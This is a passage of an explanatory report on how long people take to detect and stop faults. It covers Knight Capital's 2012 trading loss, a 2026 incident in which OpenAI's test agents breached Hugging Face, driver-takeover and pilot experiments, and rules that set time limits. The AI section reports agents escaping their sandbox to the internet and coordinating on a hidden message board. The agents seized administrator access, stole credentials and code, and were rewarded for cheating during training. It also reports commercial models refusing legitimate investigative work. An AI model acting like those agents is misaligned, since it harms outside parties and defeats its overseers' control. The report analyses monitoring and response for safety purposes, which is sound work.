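- reject orders that would take a customer or the firm as a whole over a preset credit or capital threshold
- reject orders that look erroneous because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders
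- send immediate reports of completed trades to the staff responsible for surveillance.

With few exceptions, the firm must control these safeguards itself. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The rule caps the harm the system can do before the controls block it. This suits accumulating harm better than a time limit would, because a cap works equally well for fast and slow faults.

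The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule in several ways. The firm had no firm-wide capital threshold that could block orders automatically, and no adequate check on orders leaving the router. A simple comparison of orders entering and leaving SMARS would have shown the fault almost at once.

*SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a jrvarma.in post written days after the order, disagreed with the SEC's finding about the router. The blogger argued that code called only by other code doesn't normally repeat earlier checks, just as a program doesn't ask for a password again at every step. He thought Knight's biggest failure was not retesting Power Peg in 2005. He is probably right that a test then would have been the cheapest remedy, but the password comparison misses the SEC's point. The 212 customer orders were valid, so checking what entered the router could not have revealed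 the fault, which was visible only in what the router sent out.

Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded the controls were sufficient. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. They also missed a warning in October 2011, when one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses in the others.

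The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, in its first enforcement action under the market access rule. It also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including its procedures for responding to incidents. ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* shows that market access is still among the market-integrity priorities in the 2026 oversight report of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator.

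### The 89 minutes before the open

Knight lost money throughout the 45 minutes that began at 9:30. The first e-mail came at 8:01, 89 minutes earlier, so the staff had 134 minutes in total, about three times as long. A repair before 9:30 would have cost almost nothing and prevented the entire loss.

Another of Knight's internal systems began generating the e-mails automatically while SMARS was processing orders for trading before the market opened. They named SMARS, described the error as "Power Peg disabled", and went to a group of employees at about one a minute. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards, when the words "Power Peg" could have pointed the technology team to the right code.

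It is uncertain how much of the 89 minutes staff could have used. Even if diagnosis had taken 40 minutes, as it did on the live system, someone who started by 8:50 could have finished before the open. They would also have had a better clue and no growing positions to distract them. But Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so the name may have meant nothing to many recipients, and a message that an obsolete feature is disabled sounds reassuring. The SEC judged that a procedure for monitoring these messages "could have prevented" the accident, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

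Under the NRC's method, none of the 89 minutes would count as time available, because nobody acknowledged the e-mails. That is fair to the people who were trying to repair a live system, but it leaves out Knight's easiest opportunity that morning. The firm could have used those minutes by sending the 97 e-mails to someone whose job was to read them.

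## AI-agent incidents of 2026: days or weeks before anyone knew

Knight's staff could see unwanted positions building up as soon as the market opened, and they knew the trades were their own. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems and stayed there for more than two days. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible about nine days after they first obtained Hugging Face's data, and about a week after the attack ended.

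An *AI agent* is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and using software without a person approving each step. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was running agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that people share.

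### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI and Hugging Face both reconstructed the attack from logs. The earliest public account is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face published a timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the Hugging Face timeline, and *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), by the consultancy noze, summarises it day by day.

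| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet | OpenAI |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First agent action that Hugging Face could recover | Schneier |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run commands on those servers | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents gain administrator control over several groups of servers | noze |
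| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code | OpenAI |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cut off network access | noze |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it | Hugging Face |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems | OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs | OpenAI |
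| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly | OpenAI |

The two companies' times don't always match. The agents attacked Hugging Face from an outside machine they had already taken over. According to noze, they had full control of it by 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI's first confirmed time is 11:34. The seven-and-a-half-hour difference doesn't change the order of events, but it is a reason not to treat any single time as accurate to the minute.

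Outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices checking part of this account (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied records of about 1,300 agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged through a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents took part in this exchange, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

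But the researchers did not examine how OpenAI detected or investigated the incident, so OpenAI is the only source for the dates on which its staff noticed something or decided to act.

### Warning signs from May onwards

In May, during training, OpenAI accidentally gave some agents tasks they couldn't complete because they had no access to the necessary files. One agent left a note in the shared service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and began to leave their own. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet without permission, and that evening one wrote a file to Hugging Face's site, the first confirmed case of an agent writing to an outside platform. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack.

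People at OpenAI noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the attack. The last column of the table shows the time from each occasion to 04:38 on 11 July, when Hugging Face first lost confidential data.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI mentions no action | About 45 days |
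| 27 June | An alert reports scanning inside the research network, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | About 14 days |
| 5 July, 19:50 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the shared service | Take the service offline, cancel the agents' credentials and rebuild it | 5 days 9 hours |

On 27 June a machine had detected the activity, and people had investigated it and found the right run. They also knew that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. In the reliability models, the advice against a stop counts towards P_c, the chance of a mistake. A faster response would not have corrected that mistake.

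Responders opened a security incident on 5 July, and OpenAI had a rebuilt service running less than five and a half hours later, at 01:16 on 6 July. But the outage had begun late on 4 July, and OpenAI doesn't explain why it took most of a day to recognise it as a security problem.

The diagnosis was also incomplete. OpenAI closed the weaknesses that the agents had used and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuild. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Similarly, what the first Lion Air crew learned about the trim may never have reached the second.

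Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have been enough to protect Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues trace the attack to runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July, so OpenAI would have had to suspend all tests of this kind until it understood what the agents were doing. Five days was plenty of time to make that decision. The suspension would have delayed some research, but no customers depended on the tests.

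An earlier stop might have been more effective. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists dates from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. According to this timeline, training of a new "highly persistent" model began on 11 June, 16 days after a team had seen agents on the internet. This model appears to have driven most of the attack. OpenAI confirms that its agents had trained while the message board and unintended internet access were available, and that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems became more common during training. Some of that behaviour had earned the model a reward. The last effective chance to keep it out of the model was therefore probably in June, weeks before the attack.

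Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI put it more mildly, accepting that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause or end a run. This addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than a faster alarm would.

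### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face had less time to act. The agents first obtained its confidential data early on Saturday 11 July and ran their first commands on its servers eleven and a half hours later. They had administrator control after 18 hours and private source code after 44. Each of these times was the last moment when stopping the agents could have prevented that part of the harm.

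Hugging Face's security systems detected the attack. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, AI-based tools connected several weak signals and identified a wider intrusion, but the alert was not rated critical, so it did not page the on-call team immediately. According to noze's summary, however, nothing combined the separate signals while the attack was running. Combining the signals revealed the attack, according to Hugging Face's notice of 16 July. This fits the first account better, though the signals may have been combined late.

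In both versions, the delay came between a machine detecting the problem and a person noticing it, as with the photocell in the packing hall. None of these accounts gives the time of the alert or of the first human response, so it is unclear how much of the 58 hours between the first data loss and the last recovered action detection took. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If its week starts on a Monday, people took at least a day and a half to notice an intrusion that had begun on Saturday morning. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

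Cutting off network access may not have been the only thing that ended the attack. The recovered log shows 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 in the first 14 hours of 13 July, when the agents were working at about a quarter of the hourly rate of 11 July. Wijk and colleagues found that many runs had ended early on 12 July and could not establish why. Two batches of agents with different starting times stopped at the same point, so a fixed time limit for each run doesn't explain the early endings. OpenAI does not claim to have stopped the agents.

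*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so their number is a poor measure of harm. It does affect how long diagnosis takes. Hugging Face used AI models to work through more than 17,000 recorded events and estimates that this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to a model it could run on its own computers, but it doesn't say how much time it lost. Wijk and colleagues also had to hand much of their reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

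### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attackers had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Willison dates the contact to 16 July, but OpenAI's later report gives the 17th.

The alert on 19 July was about agents in a later run that were taking control of OpenAI's own research systems, not about Hugging Face. While cleaning up, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that earlier agents had stored outside OpenAI. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and it replied that it had already cancelled two after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's shared service and the outside account that the agents had used for storage during its own investigation.

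OpenAI had records of the runs but didn't know of any harm outside the company, while Hugging Face knew about the harm but not who was running the agents. The public accounts do not show whether Hugging Face had already noticed OpenAI's address when the two companies spoke on 17 July. If it had, a more detailed conversation might have saved three days.

The table lists separately how long OpenAI took to begin stopping the agents and how long it took to learn what they had done to Hugging Face.

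| Clock starts at | Until OpenAI begins stopping the runs | Until OpenAI connects them with Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| First confirmed unauthorised internet access (26 May) | 54 days | About 55 days |
| First security alert (27 June) | About 22 days | About 23 days |
| Agents regain internet access (8 July) | 11 days 18 hours | 12 to 13 days |
| Hugging Face first loses data (11 July) | 8 days 13 hours | About 9 days |
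| Alert on OpenAI's systems (19 July) | 5 hours 34 minutes | 12 to 36 hours |

Ninety-seven per cent of the time between the first loss of data and OpenAI beginning to stop the runs passed before the alert. This figure understates how long detection took, because the alert wasn't about the attack. If the later agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

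The stop on 19 July came too late to help Hugging Face, because the last recovered action on its systems had happened almost six days before the alert. Stopping the runs protected OpenAI's own systems and anyone the agents might have attacked next.

### The five and a half hours after the alert

The alert came at 12:03 UTC, shortly after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI doesn't record when a person first read it, so the interval before 17:37 could be mostly waiting, mostly diagnosis, or a mixture. What can be timed is the agents' progress in the meantime:

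- After 2 hours 40 minutes they were reading 956 stored secrets, such as keys to other systems.
- After 3 hours 56 minutes they had full control of the machine underneath the shared service.
- After 4 hours 45 minutes one of them created a new administrator account.

A stop within two and a half hours would have prevented all of these. One agent also completed its original hacking task three minutes before responders began ending the runs.

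Actuation continued for days after responders began to stop the runs. OpenAI does not say when the last active run ended. Responders deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after they began. Early that day they also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the family of models behind the attack, but found another copy in use and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

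The later steps were partly precautions, and nothing suggests that the last copy was doing harm. Still, OpenAI's response time could reasonably be five and a half hours, half a day or ten days, depending on what counts as stopped.

### Safeguards missing from the test

OpenAI uses a second AI model in some of its products to review an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. The reviewing model can block an action or ask the user to confirm it. After the attack, OpenAI ran this check on the records of some of the agents involved and found that it would have flagged most of their dangerous actions. Such a check works like an automatic trip and could have cut the detection time from days to seconds.

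The result is preliminary, and OpenAI obtained it from agents it already knew had misbehaved. A trip also has to let legitimate work continue, which is hard in a test whose purpose is hacking. According to OpenAI, the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests in its products would have classified the agents' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. The filters would therefore have stopped the test along with the attack, so OpenAI had left them out.

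A narrower trip that ended the run on any traffic to outside addresses might have worked better, since agents that are supposed to have no internet access should produce none. But the shared service that carried the agents' traffic also fetched software for legitimate tasks. OpenAI would have needed to tell the two kinds of request apart, though it would not have needed to know what the agents were trying to do.

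### Shorter cases

On 18 June, while OpenAI was still training the model that later drove most of the Hugging Face attack, an AI agent gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later, and the Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Detection therefore took at least half of the total time, even though OpenAI had been investigating its agents since July. The 10 to 40 days between learning and reporting did not delay a stop, but the government could not check its systems for damage until it knew.

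Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had reached outside systems during tests, in incidents dating back to April. The earliest incident happened 91 to 120 days before the disclosure. Anthropic knew by 30 July at the latest, so some of those days may have gone to investigating the incidents rather than detecting them. The tests had already taken place, so faster detection would mainly have prevented later tests from repeating the fault.

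OpenAI may have responded faster to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past the filtering on its network access and OpenAI stopped the run. On 27 June, its staff had traced suspicious activity to a run and left it going, so the decision to stop seems to have become easier. The date alone doesn't show whether the stop took minutes or most of a day. Comparing it with the five and a half hours in July would require knowing when the agent first made outside contact, when a person learned of it and when the run ended.

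## Experiments on how long people take to notice, understand and act

Accident records often don't show when people noticed the problem, as with OpenAI's alert of 19 July. Experimenters know when the fault started, because they cause it themselves. Most of the evidence concerns drivers, with less on pilots and nuclear plant operators.

### Taking back control of a car

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads or watches a video while the car drives itself. The car then meets something it can't handle, such as a crashed vehicle in its lane, and asks the driver to take over. The *takeover time* runs from this request, or from when the hazard appears if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The *time budget* is the intervention window measured from the same moment until the car reaches the hazard.

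*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average of the 520 mean take-over times was 2.72 seconds, but the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest condition, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

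Drivers who have more time to take over control take longer to do so. The table gives the four most common time budgets in 25 earlier studies. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed these studies, and Zhang and colleagues summarise them.

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Share of the budget used |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 38% |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 51% |
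| 6 s | 2.69 s | 45% |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 43% |

These averages come from different studies, so other conditions also varied. Meta-analyses cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) found a smaller effect of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for each extra second of time budget.

Takeover time can overstate the time needed, because a driver with 7 seconds may check the mirrors and sit up before taking the wheel, and could have acted sooner if the hazard had been closer. In the reliability models, the time needed doesn't depend on the time available. If people speed up when they have less time, they miss fewer deadlines than the models predict. In the worked example, with medians of 10 minutes needed and 20 minutes available, a correlation of +0.5 between the logarithms of the two times lowers the chance of being late from 12 to about 6 per cent. But several studies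 found that drivers with little time braked or steered dangerously hard.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of one change.

| Change | Effect on the mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
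| Watching or reading something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Any takeover request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual request alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and choose to act early.

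Average times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control when nothing was urgent, after monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the fastest took 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7. Drivers who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more.

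Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and calculated a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers. These drivers took less than half as long as the simulator average, but they were probably test drivers paid to watch the road, so the difference doesn't show that ordinary drivers take longer in simulators than in real cars.

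Some real cars give drivers far less time than the experiments do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes track and road trials in which two cars drifting out of their lane issued takeover requests only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left it. Even at the manufacturers' average of 1.14 seconds, a driver who relied on the request would have taken over too late.

### From touching the controls to controlling the car

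Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first action. Many count an action once the driver has turned the steering wheel 2 degrees or pressed the brake through 10 per cent of its travel, and some count only a button press. By this measure, the packing-hall worker's response would end when her hand reached the stop button, while the belt was still moving.

Newer studies take several measurements of how a driver takes back control. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) separately times when the driver presses the button, looks back at the road, and starts consciously controlling the car. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026), which tests visual signals and vibrations in the seat, also measures how sharply the car accelerates, brakes or swerves afterwards. A driver who responds quickly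 but wrenches the wheel does well on response time and badly on this measure.

For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers from everyday journeys rather than simulated ones. The takeovers were by 364 drivers in cars with assisted steering and speed control, and Wang and Zhou checked 6,206 of them by hand. They measured danger mainly by *time to collision*, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

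In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The danger took a median of 2.1 seconds to ease, and in about a quarter of cases it had not eased after five.

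Drivers tend to step in while a gap is shrinking, and it goes on shrinking until the brakes have slowed the car enough, so the figures don't show that taking over made things worse. They measure actuation, which takeover times mostly leave out. The switch-off came a median of 0.08 seconds after the driver's first action, so the 2.1 seconds can be added to Zhang and colleagues' 2.7, giving nearly 5 seconds from the request until the danger has eased. The sum is rough because the two figures come from different drivers and situations.

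Wang and Zhou couldn't measure how long drivers took to notice the hazard, because no alert marked when to start timing, but they found that some drivers responded late. After the takeover, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds in 40 per cent of 323 cases of rapid closing that reviewers judged critical to safety.

Drivers can take much longer to steer steadily again than to touch the wheel. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, switched a simulated car's automation off either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. At 70 mph, the drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car in its lane, according to the *Literature Review of Handover Issues* from Venturer, a British driverless-car project. The car would travel more than a kilometre in that time. This is a poor estimate of the time needed in an emergency,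 because a driver can avoid an obstacle without perfect steering. It is still a good reason not to treat the first touch of the wheel as the end of the response.

A study of napping drivers shows even more clearly that people who take over quickly don't necessarily drive well. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, studied 24 people who napped in a simulator while the car drove itself. The car woke them, raised their seats and gave them 30 seconds to press a button. After light sleep, they took over more slowly than when they had been awake. After deeper sleep, the delay was smaller and not statistically significant, but they made more driving errors.

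### Why a mean is the wrong limit

Suppose a designer gave every driver 2.72 seconds because that is the average takeover time. Takeover times are skewed, like those of nuclear crews. In the 14 studies that reported both, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median. For a lognormal distribution with log standard deviation σ,

mean / median = exp(σ² / 2), so σ = √(2 ln 1.123) ≈ 0.48

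This is just under the 0.5 used in the worked example for nuclear crews. A mean of 2.72 seconds gives a median of 2.42 seconds, and the curve shows the share of drivers who would miss a given time limit.

| Time limit | Drivers who would miss it |
|---|---|
| 2.4 s (median) | 50% |
| 2.7 s (mean) | 40% |
| 4 s | 15% |
| 5.3 s | 5% |
| 7.4 s | 1% |
| 10.7 s | 0.1% |

The time limit has to be nearly three times the mean before only one driver in a hundred misses it. This calculation treats the average study as a single population and assumes that the curve holds for very slow drivers, for whom there is almost no data. By this curve, only one driver in 100,000 would take longer than about 19 seconds, but one of the 26 drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study did, although that driver was under no time pressure.

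The published mean takeover times are somewhat low, because researchers can't record a time for someone who never reacts. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from drivers whose takeover times are beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as those who are asleep. They also warn that their study's results can't establish a safe time budget, and they recommend that researchers publish every individual time.

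Designers could instead adjust the time budget to each driver. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long the driver will take and adding a buffer. They also caution against very long budgets, because a driver may mistake an early request to take over for a false alarm. These predictions are still imprecise. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, adding measures of the driver's awareness of the situation to one model reduced its typical error in predicting the time of the button press only from 0.68 to 0.62 seconds.

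### Pilots who know what is coming

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator on three emergencies: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when each emergency was presented in the way familiar from training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when it came unexpectedly.

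Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty pilots recovered from both an expected stall and a surprise one, and fewer of them followed the recovery steps correctly in the surprise stall. In terms of the reliability models, surprise raised the chance of a mistake (P_c) as well as the time needed, so more time might not have been enough.

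A runaway trim is harder, since the pilot has to recognise a slow movement of the stabiliser among other warnings. Boeing had evidence of this before the 737 MAX entered service. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. The first MCAS command on flight 302 lasted nine seconds, so a pilot that slow would have faced its full effect. One pilot's time is weak evidence of the average, but an airline crew could hardly be expected to respond faster than a test pilot at the company that designed the system.

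Training can reduce the effect of surprise. In a later experiment (2018), Landman and colleagues trained one group of pilots on varied, unpredictable faults and another on predictable ones. The first group then handled a surprising, unfamiliar fault better than the second. The FAA's written directive to 737 MAX pilots could not provide this kind of practice.

### Crews in control rooms

Nuclear operators work in teams, follow written procedures and usually have minutes rather than seconds to act. The best-known timings are for a ruptured steam generator tube, which lets radioactive reactor water leak into the steam system. The crew must work out which generator is leaking and isolate it.

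Boring and colleagues present timings from the International HRA (human reliability analysis) Empirical Study, in which 14 crews of licensed operators faced this accident in a simulator at Halden, Norway. In the simple version, the usual radiation alarms pointed to the leaking generator. In the complicated version, a steam pipe broke at the same time and those alarms didn't appear.

| | Simple rupture | Complicated rupture |
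|---|---|---|
| Fastest crew | About 10 min | About 20 min |
| Slowest crew | About 21 min | About 45 min |
| Time limit in the study | 20 min | 25 min |
| Crews that missed the limit | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

Isolating the generator took much the same physical work in both versions, so crews spent most of the extra time on diagnosis. In the complicated version, the slowest crew needed more than twice as long as the fastest. A plant that timed its crews only on the simple rupture would conclude that 25 minutes was ample, but half the crews missed that limit when the usual alarms were absent.

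*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021), the NRC's data collection, covers the same kind of accident. It compares crews' times in simple and complicated ruptures, and separately lists conditions that change the time needed. This makes the timings more useful than a single average, although data on one well-studied accident doesn't show how long crews would need for every fault they might meet.

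When analysts have no measurements, they make assumptions about how complexity affects the time people need. Boring and colleagues describe earlier simulations that set the typical time for an action at 5 minutes if it was of ordinary complexity, 15 if moderate and 45 if high. This ninefold range is a modelling choice. The Halden crews' times roughly doubled between two versions of the same accident, but that comparison covers a single action.

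Alarms help only if people believe them. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, some of which were false. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, so if a quarter were real, they answered about a quarter of all the alarms. This is a reasonable way to divide attention, but it means some real alarms go unanswered, however loud they are.

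### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Most of these experiments begin with a signal, but the operator at Tempe had to watch for hazards without one. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s.

To study a problem the Royal Air Force had with its radar operators, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), he found that they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour, although they were rested and willing and had nothing else to do.

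Automation also gives people a reason to look elsewhere. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask those people to monitor the machine, which people also do badly. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Forty volunteers flew a simple simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and had to catch any engine faults that an automatic monitoring system missed.

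For some volunteers, the automatic system caught a constant share of the faults, either high or low. For others, its performance alternated between good and poor every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. When they had no other tasks, they noticed nearly all the failures. People seem to move their attention to other work once they think they know what the machine will do.

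The comparison was between steady and changing automation, so it doesn't by itself prove that people pay less attention to a more reliable machine. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested that more directly in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* and found that monitoring got worse as reliability rose. People can therefore take longer to notice a failure in a more reliable system.

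A more reliable machine may still be safer overall, even if its operator misses a larger share of its failures. Suppose a machine fails 100 times a year and its operator misses one failure in ten. An improved version fails 10 times a year, but its operator has come to trust it and misses half of the failures. Missed failures fall from ten a year to five, although each failure is five times as likely to be missed. Accident investigators see only those five, and will find an inattentive operator each time.

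Car makers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders to look at the road or hold the wheel. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether this works. On a test track, 76 drivers supervised a car that drove itself reliably for about half an hour and then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. The reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28 per cent) still hit the object while looking at it. Telling drivers about the system's limits beforehand didn't prevent this.

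Those 21 drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. They were slow to understand that they had to act, and a camera that tracks the driver's gaze can't detect that delay. Gaze tracking can help when a driver looks away, as the Tempe operator did, but it helps less when a driver is watching the road and trusts the car.

Drivers can also learn to satisfy the monitoring system without staying attentive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, which reminds drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. They received 3,858 attention warnings. Over the weeks, they learned how long they could do something else before they had to respond, and fewer warnings escalated. A predictable reminder is useful because it limits how long drivers look away, but it doesn't keep them ready to respond throughout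 the drive.

### What laboratory times leave out

*Highly automated driving* describes a typical 2025 procedure. Volunteers learned how the car would signal them to take over, practised switching the automation on and off, and then had eight seconds to do so in the test. Tomzig and colleagues gave every driver a practice takeover before each session. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the same people took part in more than one condition.

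This practice probably makes the measured times too short. Drivers took over one second faster the second time than the first, and those who could anticipate the request were half a second faster than those who couldn't. These effects overlap and shouldn't be added together, but each is large compared with the average of 2.7 seconds. A driver who faces a failure after months without one will probably be slower than nearly every volunteer in these studies.

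One bias could instead make response times measured in simulators too long. Zhang and colleagues point out that drivers who feel no danger may be less inclined to hurry. A real obstacle might make some people respond faster, but it is unlikely to help those who haven't noticed it, and they matter most for safety.

An experiment that starts at the request to take over also leaves out the time the car took to detect that it needed help, which accounted for most of the time at Tempe. The operator there braked within 1.7 seconds of looking up, faster than the average volunteer.

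Volunteers in these experiments also know how to respond. A driver only has to brake, steer or press a button, and a nuclear crew has a written procedure for a ruptured tube. In the real accidents, Knight Capital's staff had to work out a response while the losses grew, and OpenAI's staff had to discover a problem outside their own company. An experimenter could stage such a fault, but would have to keep the participants from knowing they were in an experiment.

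## Time limits written into rules, standards and company procedures

Volunteers in experiments know that they will have to respond, and most do so within seconds. Rule writers have to set a time limit for people who don't know they will have to respond, and decide which part of the response it covers. Existing limits differ widely in length and in what they cover.

Some limits cover the actuator's part of the response, which starts when the system receives the signal to stop. Others give people a minimum time to act by forbidding designers to assume that anyone will act sooner. A few set a maximum time for the response itself or for one stage of it.

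| Setting | Limit | Stage timed | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press behind a light curtain | No fixed time; the stopping time sets a distance | Actuation | A hand breaks a beam |
| OpenAI's research models | At most 35 seconds | Actuation | The control system receives a stop instruction |
| Car that keeps its own lane | At least 10 seconds | The driver's response | The car asks the driver to take over |
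| Nuclear plant, German standard | At least 30 minutes | The operators' response | The accident begins |
| Trading firm in the EU | At most 5 seconds | Detection by a machine | The "relevant event" |
| OpenAI's monitoring alerts | Target of 30 minutes | Detection by a machine | The monitors surface concerning activity |
| OpenAI's responders | 30 minutes, then pause | Diagnosis by people | The responders are paged |

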